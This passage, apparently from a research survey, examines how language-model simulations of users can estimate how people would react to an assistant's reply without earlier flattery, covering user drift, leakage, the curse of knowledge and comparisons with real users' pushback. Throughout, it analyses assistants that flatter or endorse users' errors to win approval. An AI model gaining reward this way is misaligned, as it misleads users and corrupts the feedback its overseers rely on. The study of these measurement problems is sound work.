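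With all these methods, the user's beliefs are only implicit in the text. *ARGUS* (2026) calls such simulators *stateless*. A *stateful* simulator first updates a written record of the user's state, then writes the user's message from it. The simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) writes private thoughts and a rating of the assistant's reply before each message, and a developer could use that rating directly as an approval score. The prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) separates emotions and intentions, which respond to each turn, from beliefs and values, which may change "slowly and only with genuine justification". Flattery gives no genuine justification, so a simulated user who followed this rule would hardly change their beliefs or values in response to it, and would be harder to sway than many real people.

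*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to produce such states. Given a post or a chat, the model describes the user's likely belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or communication style. A second model scores how well each description fits the person's real reply, and these scores are the training rewards. On chats with assistants, the trained model scored 6.1 out of 100 for matching the real reply, against 2.5 for UserLM-8b. The same base model scored 5.8 when trained without the written states, so the states added little on this kind of data. The states are also guesses that fit the reply, since nobody asked the people what they believed.

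It would be hard to specify what a simulated user knows. In *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) point out that two people who both say they know how a mathematical method works may know very different things. They suggest a "belief update" function, which would add new preferences to the simulated user's context as the conversation goes on, but warn that building one for subjects such as education may be a research problem in itself.

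### Branching the conversation

To estimate the counterfactual reaction with any of these simulators, a developer would proceed as follows.

1. Describe the user as they were before the conversation, including what they know, what they want and how far they trust the assistant.
2. Run the baseline conversation. A default assistant opens neutrally, and the simulated user responds, up to the point where the real reply came.
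3. Record the user's state at that point, such as how good they think their business plan is.
4. Show the real reply to the user in that state, and record whether they approve.
5. Repeat this many times and average the verdicts, because every run turns out differently.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used an early form of this procedure in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a network to predict how preferences change, using logs of what a recommender had shown and what users had chosen. They then used it to estimate the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, and scored the items users chose under the real recommender by these baseline preferences. The users were simulated, so they could check the network's estimates. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences it had produced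 and −1.09 by the true baseline preferences. The network's estimate of the second figure was 2.05, which was much too high but still ranked this recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong, because a developer who has only the log may ask a model to describe the user from the whole conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator trained on such descriptions carries the effects of the logged assistant's behaviour into conversations with other assistants. Suppose customers buy product A 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it and product B 20% of the time, and the logged assistant recommended each equally often. Half the customers in the log then get the label "buyer". A simulator that assigns labels in that proportion will report 50% sales even for an assistant that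 always recommends A, when the correct figure is 80%. Similarly, if flattery made a user deferential, the model could label them "trusting", and the simulated user could then stay trusting through the neutral opening. The summaries behind UserLM-8b also come from complete conversations, though they are general enough to limit the problem.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend fixing the user's initial state, and a rule for how that state responds to the assistant, before the conversation starts. The simulator then updates the state each turn, using only what has happened so far. They tested turn-by-turn states, without the fixed rule, on shoe-shopping assistants that the simulators had not encountered in training. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message, a simulator with a turn-by-turn state wrote 14.1, and one trained on whole-conversation labels wrote 25.4. A baseline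 conversation involves the same kind of switch to a different assistant, but message length is weak evidence of whether beliefs change as they should.

### No clean state to transfer

In the recommender, a user's preferences were a list of numbers, so scoring an item by the baseline preferences took one multiplication. A text-only language model has no such list. It generates each message from the text before it, so anything missing from that text may not persist.

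Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate runs, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had picked a number, its probabilities of answering yes would add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.1, so they were denying almost every number. In another test, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers wrote the object and the correct rankings into the prompt, this rose only to 27.5%. These models are now old, but a model playing a user who silently distrusts the assistant faces the same difficulty.

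The developer therefore has to move the baseline state from step 3 to step 4 as text, and there are three obvious ways to do it:

- **Add the real reply to the baseline transcript.** No flattery gets through from the earlier turns, but the reply may answer a question that this user never asked.
- **Keep the real transcript and tell the model that the user is sceptical.** The reply makes sense, but the flattery and the user's delighted response are still there to read, which invites leakage.
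- **Replace both transcripts with a summary of the baseline state.** This is the cleanest option, but the summary will leave things out.

The model has to fill in whatever the text omits, and it can use anything in its context, including what the assistant wrote.

### One persona, different people

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains how the simulated user can differ between two conversations that start from the same persona. In its example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other speaks generally. People who have technical conversations about exercise tend to be athletes, so the model plays a serious athlete with the first coach and someone less active with the second. If the simulated man seems happier with the second coach, the reason may only be that less active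 men are easier to please.

The argument needs four symbols. L is what the persona states, here age and sex. X is everything that was true of the user before the conversation, stated or not. A is what the assistant does, and Y is the user's reaction. When researchers assign real people to assistants at random, the average reaction to an assistant that does a is

Σ_X E[Y | a, X, L] · P(X | L)

This takes the average reaction of each kind of person and weights it by how common that kind is among people who fit the persona. The weights, P(X | L), don't depend on the assistant, because people are who they are before it says anything. A language model instead produces

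Σ_X E[Y | a, X, L] · P(X | a, L)

After the assistant's turn, the model weights its prediction of the user toward people who fit the persona *and* would be in a conversation with this assistant. Models learn this association from ordinary text, in which people choose what they read and whom they talk to. The assistant's turn thus helps determine who the user was before it, which Lin and colleagues call *user drift*. They conclude that even when a researcher gives every persona both treatments, an experiment on simulated users resembles an observational study, in which different kinds of people end up in different groups.

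The apparent effect of an assistant's behaviour is therefore the true effect plus a selection bias. In an invented example, 70% of café owners have run a business before. These experienced owners approve a bad reply 20% of the time, newcomers approve it 60% of the time, and flattery changes nobody's mind. True approval is 32% after any opening. A model told only to play a café owner might infer from a neutral question about profit margins that the owner is experienced, and play an experienced owner in 80% of runs. After a gushing compliment, it might do so in only 40%. Simulated approval is then 28% after the neutral opening and 44% after flattery, an effect of 16 points where the true effect is zero. If the model instead took flattery as a sign of experience, the bias could hide a real effect.

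The counterfactual reaction is meant to exclude changes in the user's beliefs, such as a café owner becoming more trusting after being flattered. User drift is different because it changes facts about the user that flattery couldn't change in a real person, such as how long they have been in business.

Kang, who argues for base models, describes human text as a mixture over possible authors, each weighted by how likely they are given the context. In a chat, that context includes the assistant's turns, so even a base model that reproduced this mixture perfectly would drift as those turns changed the weights. Lin and colleagues did not test base models.

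### Testing for drift

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues borrowed *negative control outcomes* from epidemiology. These are outcomes that the treatment cannot affect, so any difference between the groups must come from something else. After each conversation, they asked the simulated user about traits such as race and citizenship. For each persona they compared the answers in the two branches using the *total variation distance*:

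TVD = ½ Σ_c |P(c | A = 1, L) − P(c | A = 0, L)|

Here c runs over the possible answers, and A = 1 and A = 0 are the two versions of the assistant's behaviour. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both branches and 1 if no answer occurs in both. If a persona is a Democrat in 60% of runs in one branch and 40% in the other, and a Republican in the rest, the distance is 0.2.

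One experiment imitated an opinion survey. The prompt contained a persona with only an age and a sex, followed by a statement either that border security should be a top concern or that immigrants contribute to the economy. The main question was whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority. The checks covered race, citizenship, party, ideology and the priority of five other issues, such as terrorism and health care.

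In the other experiments, the simulated user asked for a book or a film. The assistant discussed a particular title and was instructed to be biased for or against it. After a few turns, the user said how likely they were to read or watch it. The checks covered the user's race, citizenship, party, ideology and whether they had heard of the title before.

Each experiment normally used 100 personas with 30 trials each. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, got only 10 personas with 5 trials each because of the cost. Small samples produce some distance by chance. For a trait that splits evenly, two sets of 30 answers from the same population differ by about 0.10 on average, and two sets of 5 by about 0.25.

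Lin and colleagues found substantial drift across models and experiments. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, and the smallest, Google's Gemma-3-4B, drifted most. The amount varied widely with books and films, and Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B drifted very little with films. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring what sort of person they are playing, which would mean that drift grows as models improve. Gemma-3-4B's result in the survey does not fit that explanation well. GPT-OSS-20B also often refused to answer the check questions, which can hide drift.

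Some checks are more convincing than others. A leading statement cannot change a person's race, but a reminder of threats to national security might make someone rank terrorism higher. Lin and colleagues did not run the same checks on people, so some of the changes in survey answers may be plausible changes of mind.

### Pinning the person down

They tried to fix this by putting more of X into the persona. After running both branches, they asked the simulated user for further details, picked one set of answers at random from the two branches combined, added it to the persona and restarted both conversations. They added two details per round. Region, income, education and marital status came early, followed by religion and how often the person attended services. The rest were answers to 20 questions about the subject of the experiment, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs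 many immigrants.

In the survey, the general demographic details at first made drift worse for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3. Similarly, adjusting for some confounders but not others can increase bias in observational studies. Adding religion and the targeted questions then reduced drift. For books and films, drift fell clearly for many models, including Gemma-4-31B in both cases, but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the assistant's behaviour changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates, although an estimate can settle on the wrong value.

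Adding detail can also distort the simulation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a fact in the prompt becomes artificially prominent in the simulated person's decisions. It also describes Gui and Toubia's 2023 proposal to tell the model what the experiment varies instead, which gave more plausible results in simulated shopping decisions. This would defeat the purpose in a study of flattery, because a user who knows that an experimenter arranged the compliment is no longer flattered by it.

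Stating a trait in a persona doesn't always keep it constant, either. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a persona's attitude to risk and checked whether this also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. When the persona included a definite preference about the unrelated choice, that choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When the persona specified that the person had no preference, it shifted in 38 to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Detailed backstories of the kind Kang uses left 41 to 71% of cases unstable.

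These tests varied the persona and not the assistant's turns, but they are relevant to two steps of the branching procedure. People often have no firm view of a subject before an assistant raises it, and "no view" is the kind of description that the models followed least reliably. Asking the simulated user about its state is also an unreliable way to record it. Two of the models that Ren and colleagues tested correctly reported a neutral colour preference at least 97% of the time, yet the colour of a brochure still affected their simulated investments.

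### When the simulated user reads manipulation

Suppose a developer keeps the real log, in which the assistant flatters the user and the user writes "You're right, I'm resigning tomorrow". The developer tells the model to judge the next reply as this person would have without the flattery. Even if the model follows the instruction perfectly, it must still infer what the person is like. It may infer that they are credulous and would have been deferential half the time even after a neutral opening, when the true figure is one in ten. The bad reply then earns 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.525, compared with 0.265 in a log with a neutral opening. Flattery gains 0.26, two thirds of what it gained from real approval. The model has removed the flattery's effect on the user's beliefs, but the flattery still raises the reward by changing who the model thinks the user is.

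Part of that inference is reasonable, because what the user wrote is evidence about them. But the flattery is not evidence about the user if the assistant would have flattered anyone. A model that reads both has no obvious way to use the user's words and ignore the flattery.

The adjustment that Lin and colleagues propose does not fully solve this either, because half of the added details come from the branch with the manipulation. In the café example, mixing the two branches gives a persona who is experienced 60% of the time, so the bad reply earns 0.36 in both and the difference within the experiment disappears. But a developer scoring a neutral opening would compare it with another neutral opening. The persona would then be experienced 80% of the time, and the bad reply would earn 0.28, so flattery would still earn 0.08 more. To avoid this, the added details should come only from the baseline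 branch, or from what the user reported before the conversation.

A developer can check for this kind of leakage without recruiting anyone by asking the simulated café owner, after each version of the conversation, how long they have been in business or whether they have taken out loans before. The real reply needs the same check, even when the model sees it after a clean baseline transcript. A reply that begins "With your experience, you already know the risks" implies that the owner is experienced, so the model can end up simulating a different owner for each candidate reply it judges.

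## Simulated replies compared with real ones in logged conversations

Asking a simulated café owner about their past can reveal that the model is playing a different person, but it can't show whether the simulated user reacts as a real café owner would. Logged conversations contain real users' reactions, so several researchers have compared simulated users' replies with those.

### Cutting a conversation before the next turn

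The researcher cuts a real conversation just before one of the user's messages and gives everything up to that point to a language model, which writes the next message as the user. The researcher then compares this message against the one the real user wrote. Both messages follow the same conversation, so a difference between them cannot come from what the assistant said earlier.

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, applied this design to WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. They gave nine open models the user's first message and the chatbot's answer, and asked for the user's second message or a sign that the user would stop there. They used 46 different prompts on 2,000 English conversations and compared the simulated messages with the real ones on 21 measures, such as length, politeness and topic. The match was weak,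 but 12 people who attempted the same task did about as well as the models on vocabulary, meaning and style, and clearly better only on syntax. Nobody can predict a stranger's next message very well, so a mismatch in one conversation proves little. Comparing rates over many conversations, such as how often users object or leave, is more useful.

The models continued the conversation 87 to 99% of the time and predicted its end less accurately than chance, while the human annotators did better than chance. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tests for this by replaying each conversation turn by turn, then prompting the simulator for one more decision after the user's last message, when the right answer is to stop. *UXBench Pro* (2026) scores feedback separately from wording, since a message can sound like the user and still express the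 wrong reaction.

A model can also misjudge how good a simulated user is. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on real technical support chats and compared them with a prompted GPT-4o-mini. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it scored its own simulated customer messages higher for coherence (4.87) than real customers' messages (4.30). Yet a trained classifier picked out GPT-4o-mini's messages with 93% accuracy, higher than for any other simulator, and human raters found its conversations the least realistic. It is safer to have a model label what each message does, without telling it who wrote the message, and then compare the counts for real and simulated users.

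### Wordier, happier and slower to leave

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared whole conversations by summarising the task in each of about 1,000 real ones and having simulated users start afresh on it. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. Prompted assistants playing the user wrote between 309 and 2,102, disclosed more about themselves and gave far more positive feedback. UserLM-8b, the model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, wrote only 90 words but came much closer to real users on feedback. It had an advantage because its training data and this test both drew on WildChat. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-8b's successor, UserLM-2.0, still trailed real conversations by 28.2% on naturalness.

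Whole conversations are a flawed test of reactions because a simulated user who explains the task at length probably gets better answers and so has more to be pleased about. The extra praise may come partly from those answers and partly from the user being easily pleased. Only a comparison from the same starting point can separate the two causes.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) draws on 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut 374 of these chats at up to three points each and had a language model rate the real and simulated messages that followed on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The simulated parents were too keen, by 0.09 steps for people who later paid and 0.40 steps for those who never did. In one case, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real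 one had written "Busy". Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for real non-buyers, and weighed up the offer in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%.

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient removed the average error but hardly changed the difference between the two groups, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator still cannot identify who should walk away. But even a perfect simulator would show such a difference, because the groups are sorted by what people did later, which is not fully predictable from the chat. For example, if two customers have identical profiles and chats so far, one might then write "Busy" and never pay, while the other asks the price and pays. A simulator given only the chat can at best produce each reply half the time, so it looks too keen compared with the first customer and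 too reluctant compared with the second. The instructed simulator had this pattern, at +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers.

Chen's comparison by sales tactic avoids this problem, because the simulator's input shows which tactic the agent used. After a pitch, real customers weighed up the offer 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. This is an effect error, so an agent trained on these simulated customers would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

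### Pushback after a challenge and after an endorsement

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured an effect error more closely related to flattery. Huang searched WildChat for replies in which the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed a position that the user had stated as their own. The main sample has 1,777 conversations, 855 with a challenge and 922 with an endorsement. For each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote three versions of the user's next message. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled every real and simulated message without being shown its source. A message counted as *pushback* if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had written, or insisted on their own position.

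Huang's measure is the *stance gap*:

D = [P_sim(pushback | challenge) − P_sim(pushback | endorsement)] − [P_real(pushback | challenge) − P_real(pushback | endorsement)]

The first bracket is how much the assistant's stance changes the simulated user's behaviour, and the second is how much it changes the real user's. A simulator that pushes back ten percentage points too often under every stance still gets D = 0, because the extra ten points cancel within the first bracket. The stance gap therefore reflects effect errors but not level errors. A negative value means the simulated user responds too little to the assistant's stance.

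| | Pushback after challenge | Pushback after endorsement | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |

Real users objected more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them. Luna objected equally often whether or not the assistant disagreed, and the 95% interval for its gap runs from −0.17 to −0.08. These figures exclude users who never replied. Counting silence as no objection in a random sample of 300 conversations gave a gap of −0.17.

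When challenged, Luna wrote more often than real users that the assistant had misread the request (21.2% of cases compared with 5.7%), typically with a phrase like "I meant". A model that read 40 of these messages classed about half as insistence phrased differently. The stance gap shrinks to between −0.08 and −0.05 if 30 to 50% of such messages are pushback, and disappears if all of them are.

The other simulators show that the two kinds of error can occur separately. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 changed their pushback about as much as real users did, but pushed back two to four times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the real rates. Huang ran the three Claude models on only 200 conversations, so their gaps are uncertain. Still, Sonnet and Opus were clearly more sensitive to stance than Luna on the same conversations.

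The frequent objections from Huang's simulated users seem inconsistent with the eager customers that Chen describes. *PRISM-X* (2026) also found simulated users more sycophantic than people from their first response to the assistant. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference. A simulated user can be easy to please about a task or a purchase and still argue about facts, and Huang selected conversations in which the assistant had taken a position on something the user claimed.

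Facts seem to explain most of Luna's objections. A model judged whether the assistant's disagreement was correct when the assistant challenged the user, and whether the user's claim was correct when the assistant endorsed it.

| The assistant | Real users push back | Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
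| Endorses a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. In the last row, Luna disputed a claim that the user it was playing had just made. For example, one user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the fall takes forever, while the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then restated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, objected that the argument failed because the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system. In a set of 20 conversations of this kind, Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10, and no real user did.

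Huang tried two remedies. In the first, the prompt included real next messages from three similar conversations with the same stance. This lowered Luna's overall pushback rate to about 24% but made it no more sensitive to stance than three random examples did. The second instructed Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, this raised the effect of stance to 0.12, close to the real users' 0.10. Most of the change came from Luna correcting its own character's claims less often. Pushback after endorsements of incorrect claims fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, while pushback after incorrect challenges fell only slightly, from 53.7% to 52.0%. The instruction also named the cue that the test measures, so the larger effect may only show that Luna followed the instruction.

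The study's main weakness is that it did not randomise the assistant's stance. Conversations in which the assistant challenges the user involve different people and subjects from those in which it endorses the user, and Huang found the two kinds with different search methods. In the largest batch found with a single method, the gap was −0.08, with an interval that only just excludes zero. The challenges were also unusually blunt. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8 to 10% of the time.

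Models also did all the labelling. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 100 conversations, the gap was again negative, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was +0.02. The correctness analysis was not part of the original plan, and its judge is from the same family as Luna, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect according to OpenAI's models. When Opus judged 144 challenges, Luna still pushed back twice as often when the assistant was wrong, but real users' pushback also nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%. The evidence that Luna corrects its own character is therefore stronger than the evidence that real users ignore correctness. All the conversations come from WildChat, and no other dataset has yet confirmed the result.

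### The curse of knowledge

Economists call it the *curse of knowledge* when people who know something cannot predict the behaviour of those who don't. Huang suggests that Luna has a similar problem. Other experiments have found this problem in simpler settings, where it is easier to say what the simulated person should know.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used the answers of 2,359 Norwegian pupils to reading comprehension questions. The pupils they compared with simulations got 69% right, while six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who may make mistakes, got between 96 and 99%. In a second method, the model noted up to four facts from the text, then answered from those notes without seeing the text again. With Meta's Llama 3.3, this reduced the gap to the pupils' average from 28 points to 4. Randomly chosen facts worked about as well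 as the most important ones, so the improvement came from having less information.

In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026), models wrote search queries for people who had not yet searched. For someone who wanted to know the symptoms of mad cow disease in humans, a model wrote a query about "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the person would probably have learned only from the results. About a third of queries contained at least one such term, and one in five still did when the models were given an explicit instruction and an example of what to avoid. These counts are probably too high, because human annotators thought that only 45.5% of the flagged terms would have required research.

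Knowledge can also affect a simulated user's judgments without appearing in what it writes. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". They told simulated people that they had never heard of the item, and none claimed to know a real one when asked. Yet the simulated people rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the invented counterparts. Some of this difference may come from the sound of the names, and Lee and colleagues did not ask real people to rate the same pairs. Still, the result means a developer can't establish what a simulated user knows by asking it.

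The problem is harder to fix in a conversation than in the reading test. Balog and Bakken could delete the text that contained the answers, but Luna's knowledge of black holes comes from its training, so it would remain even if parts of the conversation were removed.

### Uninfluenced users and expert judges

The counterfactual reaction leaves out only the effects of what the assistant did earlier. The user still reads the actual reply, and someone whom no assistant has ever flattered may well object more when contradicted. If real users do so for reasons of their own, a simulated user that reacts in the same way to praise and criticism has an effect error, even though it may appeal to developers because flattery doesn't seem to affect it.

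Luna's corrections also depart from how an uninfluenced user would react, because an *expert judge* replaces false beliefs that the user would have kept. The uninfluenced version of the black hole enthusiast probably still thinks that nothing ever falls in, but Luna judges the assistant's reply as a physicist would.

Huang's figures suggest how differently real users and Luna would train an assistant. Suppose a user states something false, the assistant either endorses or corrects it, and its reward is 1 if the user does not push back and 0 otherwise. Real users push back after 12.2% of such endorsements and 19.3% of such corrections, so the average reward is 0.07 higher for endorsing the error. Luna pushes back after 58.1% of endorsements and 21.1% of corrections, so the average reward is 0.37 higher for correcting it. If β is 4 and the assistant initially does each half the time, training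 on real users would raise endorsement to 57%, while training on Luna would raise correction to 81%. The rates come from different conversations, so this only illustrates the direction and rough size of the difference.

A developer may well prefer the second assistant, but it would be honest because Luna knows the answer, not because anyone had worked out what an uninfluenced user thinks. If the aim is an honest assistant, scoring replies for accuracy is simpler. Treating an expert judge as the user causes three problems.

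A simulated user and an assistant built from related models probably share mistakes. If both wrongly believe that a user is wrong, the assistant earns a reward for "correcting" someone who was right, and a real user's objection does not affect the reward.

Many of the beliefs in question, such as political opinions, also have no agreed right answer. With the path-specific objective, designers don't have to specify what people ought to think. Using an expert judge as the simulator removes this benefit, because it rewards the assistant for agreeing with the simulator's opinions.

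An expert also doesn't need an explanation to recognize a correct reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uninfluenced users approve a correct reply 80% of the time with an explanation and 40% without one, while an expert approves both 95% of the time. Training an assistant on the expert's verdicts would not reward explanations, even though they double the approval rate among users.

Huang's second remedy made Luna act somewhat less like an expert and more like a user. The simulated user corrected its own claims less often but disputed the assistant's mistakes as much as before. The instruction may also have changed which person Luna was playing, a form of the user drift that Lin and colleagues describe.

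### Reactions from users who are already influenced

Tests that cut off a logged conversation and simulate the user's next message treat the real message as the right answer. That is the wrong standard for the counterfactual reaction whenever the assistant has already influenced the user. In the business plan example, 65.5% of flattered users approve the bad reply. A simulated user that matched the log perfectly would also approve it 65.5% of the time, so flattery would raise the reward as much as it does with real users' approval. A simulated user that gave the correct rate of 26.5% would appear 39 percentage points too harsh. Making a simulator match such logs more closely can therefore increase leakage.

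A developer can test the simulator on logged conversations in which the assistant opened neutrally, since these contain real reactions from users in something like the baseline state. Removing the flattery from other conversations doesn't help with testing, because the log contains no real reaction to the edited version. A simulator that gets the neutral conversations wrong is unlikely to do better on harder cases. But the users in these conversations may differ from those whom the assistant flattered. They were also reacting to assistant replies that followed a neutral opening, whereas the developer needs a reaction to the reply that followed flattery.

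A simulator that matches users' logged replies to one assistant may not predict their replies to another. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, for simulators trained on labels from finished conversations, changing the assistant can make the mismatch between simulated and real conversations grow exponentially with the number of turns. Using a neutral assistant for a baseline conversation is such a change, so a good match with the original log is weaker evidence the more turns come before the reply being predicted.

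The next message is also an imperfect measure of approval. Some dissatisfied users leave without objecting, and a log seldom shows whether someone left because they were annoyed or because they had what they needed, so a researcher has to ask them. In Huang's random sample, real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna left slightly more often after an endorsement.

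## Simulated users compared with the people they copy

Researchers can recruit people, give them a task and ask what they think of a reply. They can then have a language model play each participant in the same task and compare its verdicts with the participants' own. Simulated users usually match the participants' average verdicts more closely than their individual ones.

### 530 people and their copies

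In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from an AI model and rated replies from 21 models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned for *PRISM-X*. Each compared four assistants without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model from Meta
- the same model after further training on everyone's ratings from 2023
- a version trained on those ratings that also learned to adapt to each rater
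- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants completed up to four rounds, covering a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they chatted with all four assistants side by side for at least two minutes, then ranked them.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics, their statement of what they wanted from an AI and a description of their values. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations with the assistants before ranking them.

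The researchers computed an overall popularity score for each assistant, once from people's rankings and once from the simulated ones. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only four assistants and a random ranking would match people's order one time in 24. The version that read the real conversations also swapped the top two assistants, which people had rated almost equally. Both versions placed the two further-trained assistants above the others. Real and simulated users both favoured longer replies, which may explain much of this agreement, since those two assistants wrote the longest.

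The researchers compared individual rankings using *Kendall's τ*, which is the number of pairs of assistants that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the six possible pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0.

| | GPT-4o reads the real conversations | GPT-4o holds its own | People's own consistency | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
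| Kendall's τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pairs in the same order (approximate) | 61% | 56% | 79% | 50% |
| Same favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |

The consistency figures compare each person's ranking with the scores out of 100 they gave the same assistants in the same round. People would probably agree with themselves less after a few weeks, so 0.57 is a generous upper limit. In another version, GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message, which did not help.

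GPT-4o's individual results were poor partly because it favoured whichever assistant came first in its prompt. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant best in 44.9% of rounds and the last one best in 7.2%. For people, the rate for each position was within four percentage points of the 25% expected if order had no effect. The researchers shuffled the order each time, so the bias helped all four assistants equally on average, but it still distorted individual rankings. A developer could reduce the bias by repeating the question with the assistants in different orders, or by having the simulated user judge one reply at a time.

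GPT-4o was two years old when *PRISM-X* appeared in May 2026, and the paper describes its prompting of the model as "relatively naive". Better simulators may well close part of the gap between simulated users and the people they copy.

### Conversations that develop differently

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it often discussed different topics from the people it was simulating. It tended to raise general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news.

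A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored the behaviour of users and assistants on scales from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.41 for sycophancy towards the assistant, compared with 1.18 for real users. They averaged 4.43 for treating the assistant as a companion, compared with 2.22. The assistants were also 0.41 points more sycophantic and 1.25 points more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones.

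To study how the two sides influenced each other, the researchers predicted each side's score from the other side's score on the previous turn, controlling for the predicted side's own previous score. A positive coefficient means that more of a behaviour on one side tended to precede more of it on the other.

| | With real users | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's sycophancy → user's | +0.057 | +0.057 |
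| User's sycophancy → assistant's | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Assistant's companionship → user's | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's companionship → assistant's | +0.139 | −0.084 |

With real users, sycophancy on either side tended to be followed by more sycophancy on the other, whereas with simulated users, the assistant became less sycophantic after the user became more so. These correlations between turns may not be causal, but they matter when simulating a baseline conversation, because its later turns depend on both sides.

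The first row is encouraging, since simulated users responded to the assistant's sycophancy about as strongly as people did. The reversal came from how the assistants responded to these unusually sycophantic users. With companionship, the simulated users themselves did not respond. Such conversations would rarely contain the mutual escalation that occurs with people, so training an assistant on them would do little to discourage it.

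### Mostly the average answer

Newer models have not solved the problem with individuals. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, re-examined simulated answers to surveys and experiments in four public datasets. They split each person's answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to this question + noise

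In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, so lasting differences can be separated from noise. General tendencies, such as always giving high ratings, accounted for 6% of the variation between people, particular responses to individual questions for 55%, and noise for 39%. The simulated participants recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular responses. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the particular responses, so these are far from random.

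If we replace the question with an assistant's reply, the particular response is how this user's reaction to the reply differs from other people's. A simulated user that misses this difference mostly predicts how much people in general would like the reply.

In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using simulated participants, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. A developer can't do this for a reply the assistant has just written, because nobody has rated it yet, but simulated participants can provide a rough estimate of the average. Across 133 questions in one dataset, their average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with people's.

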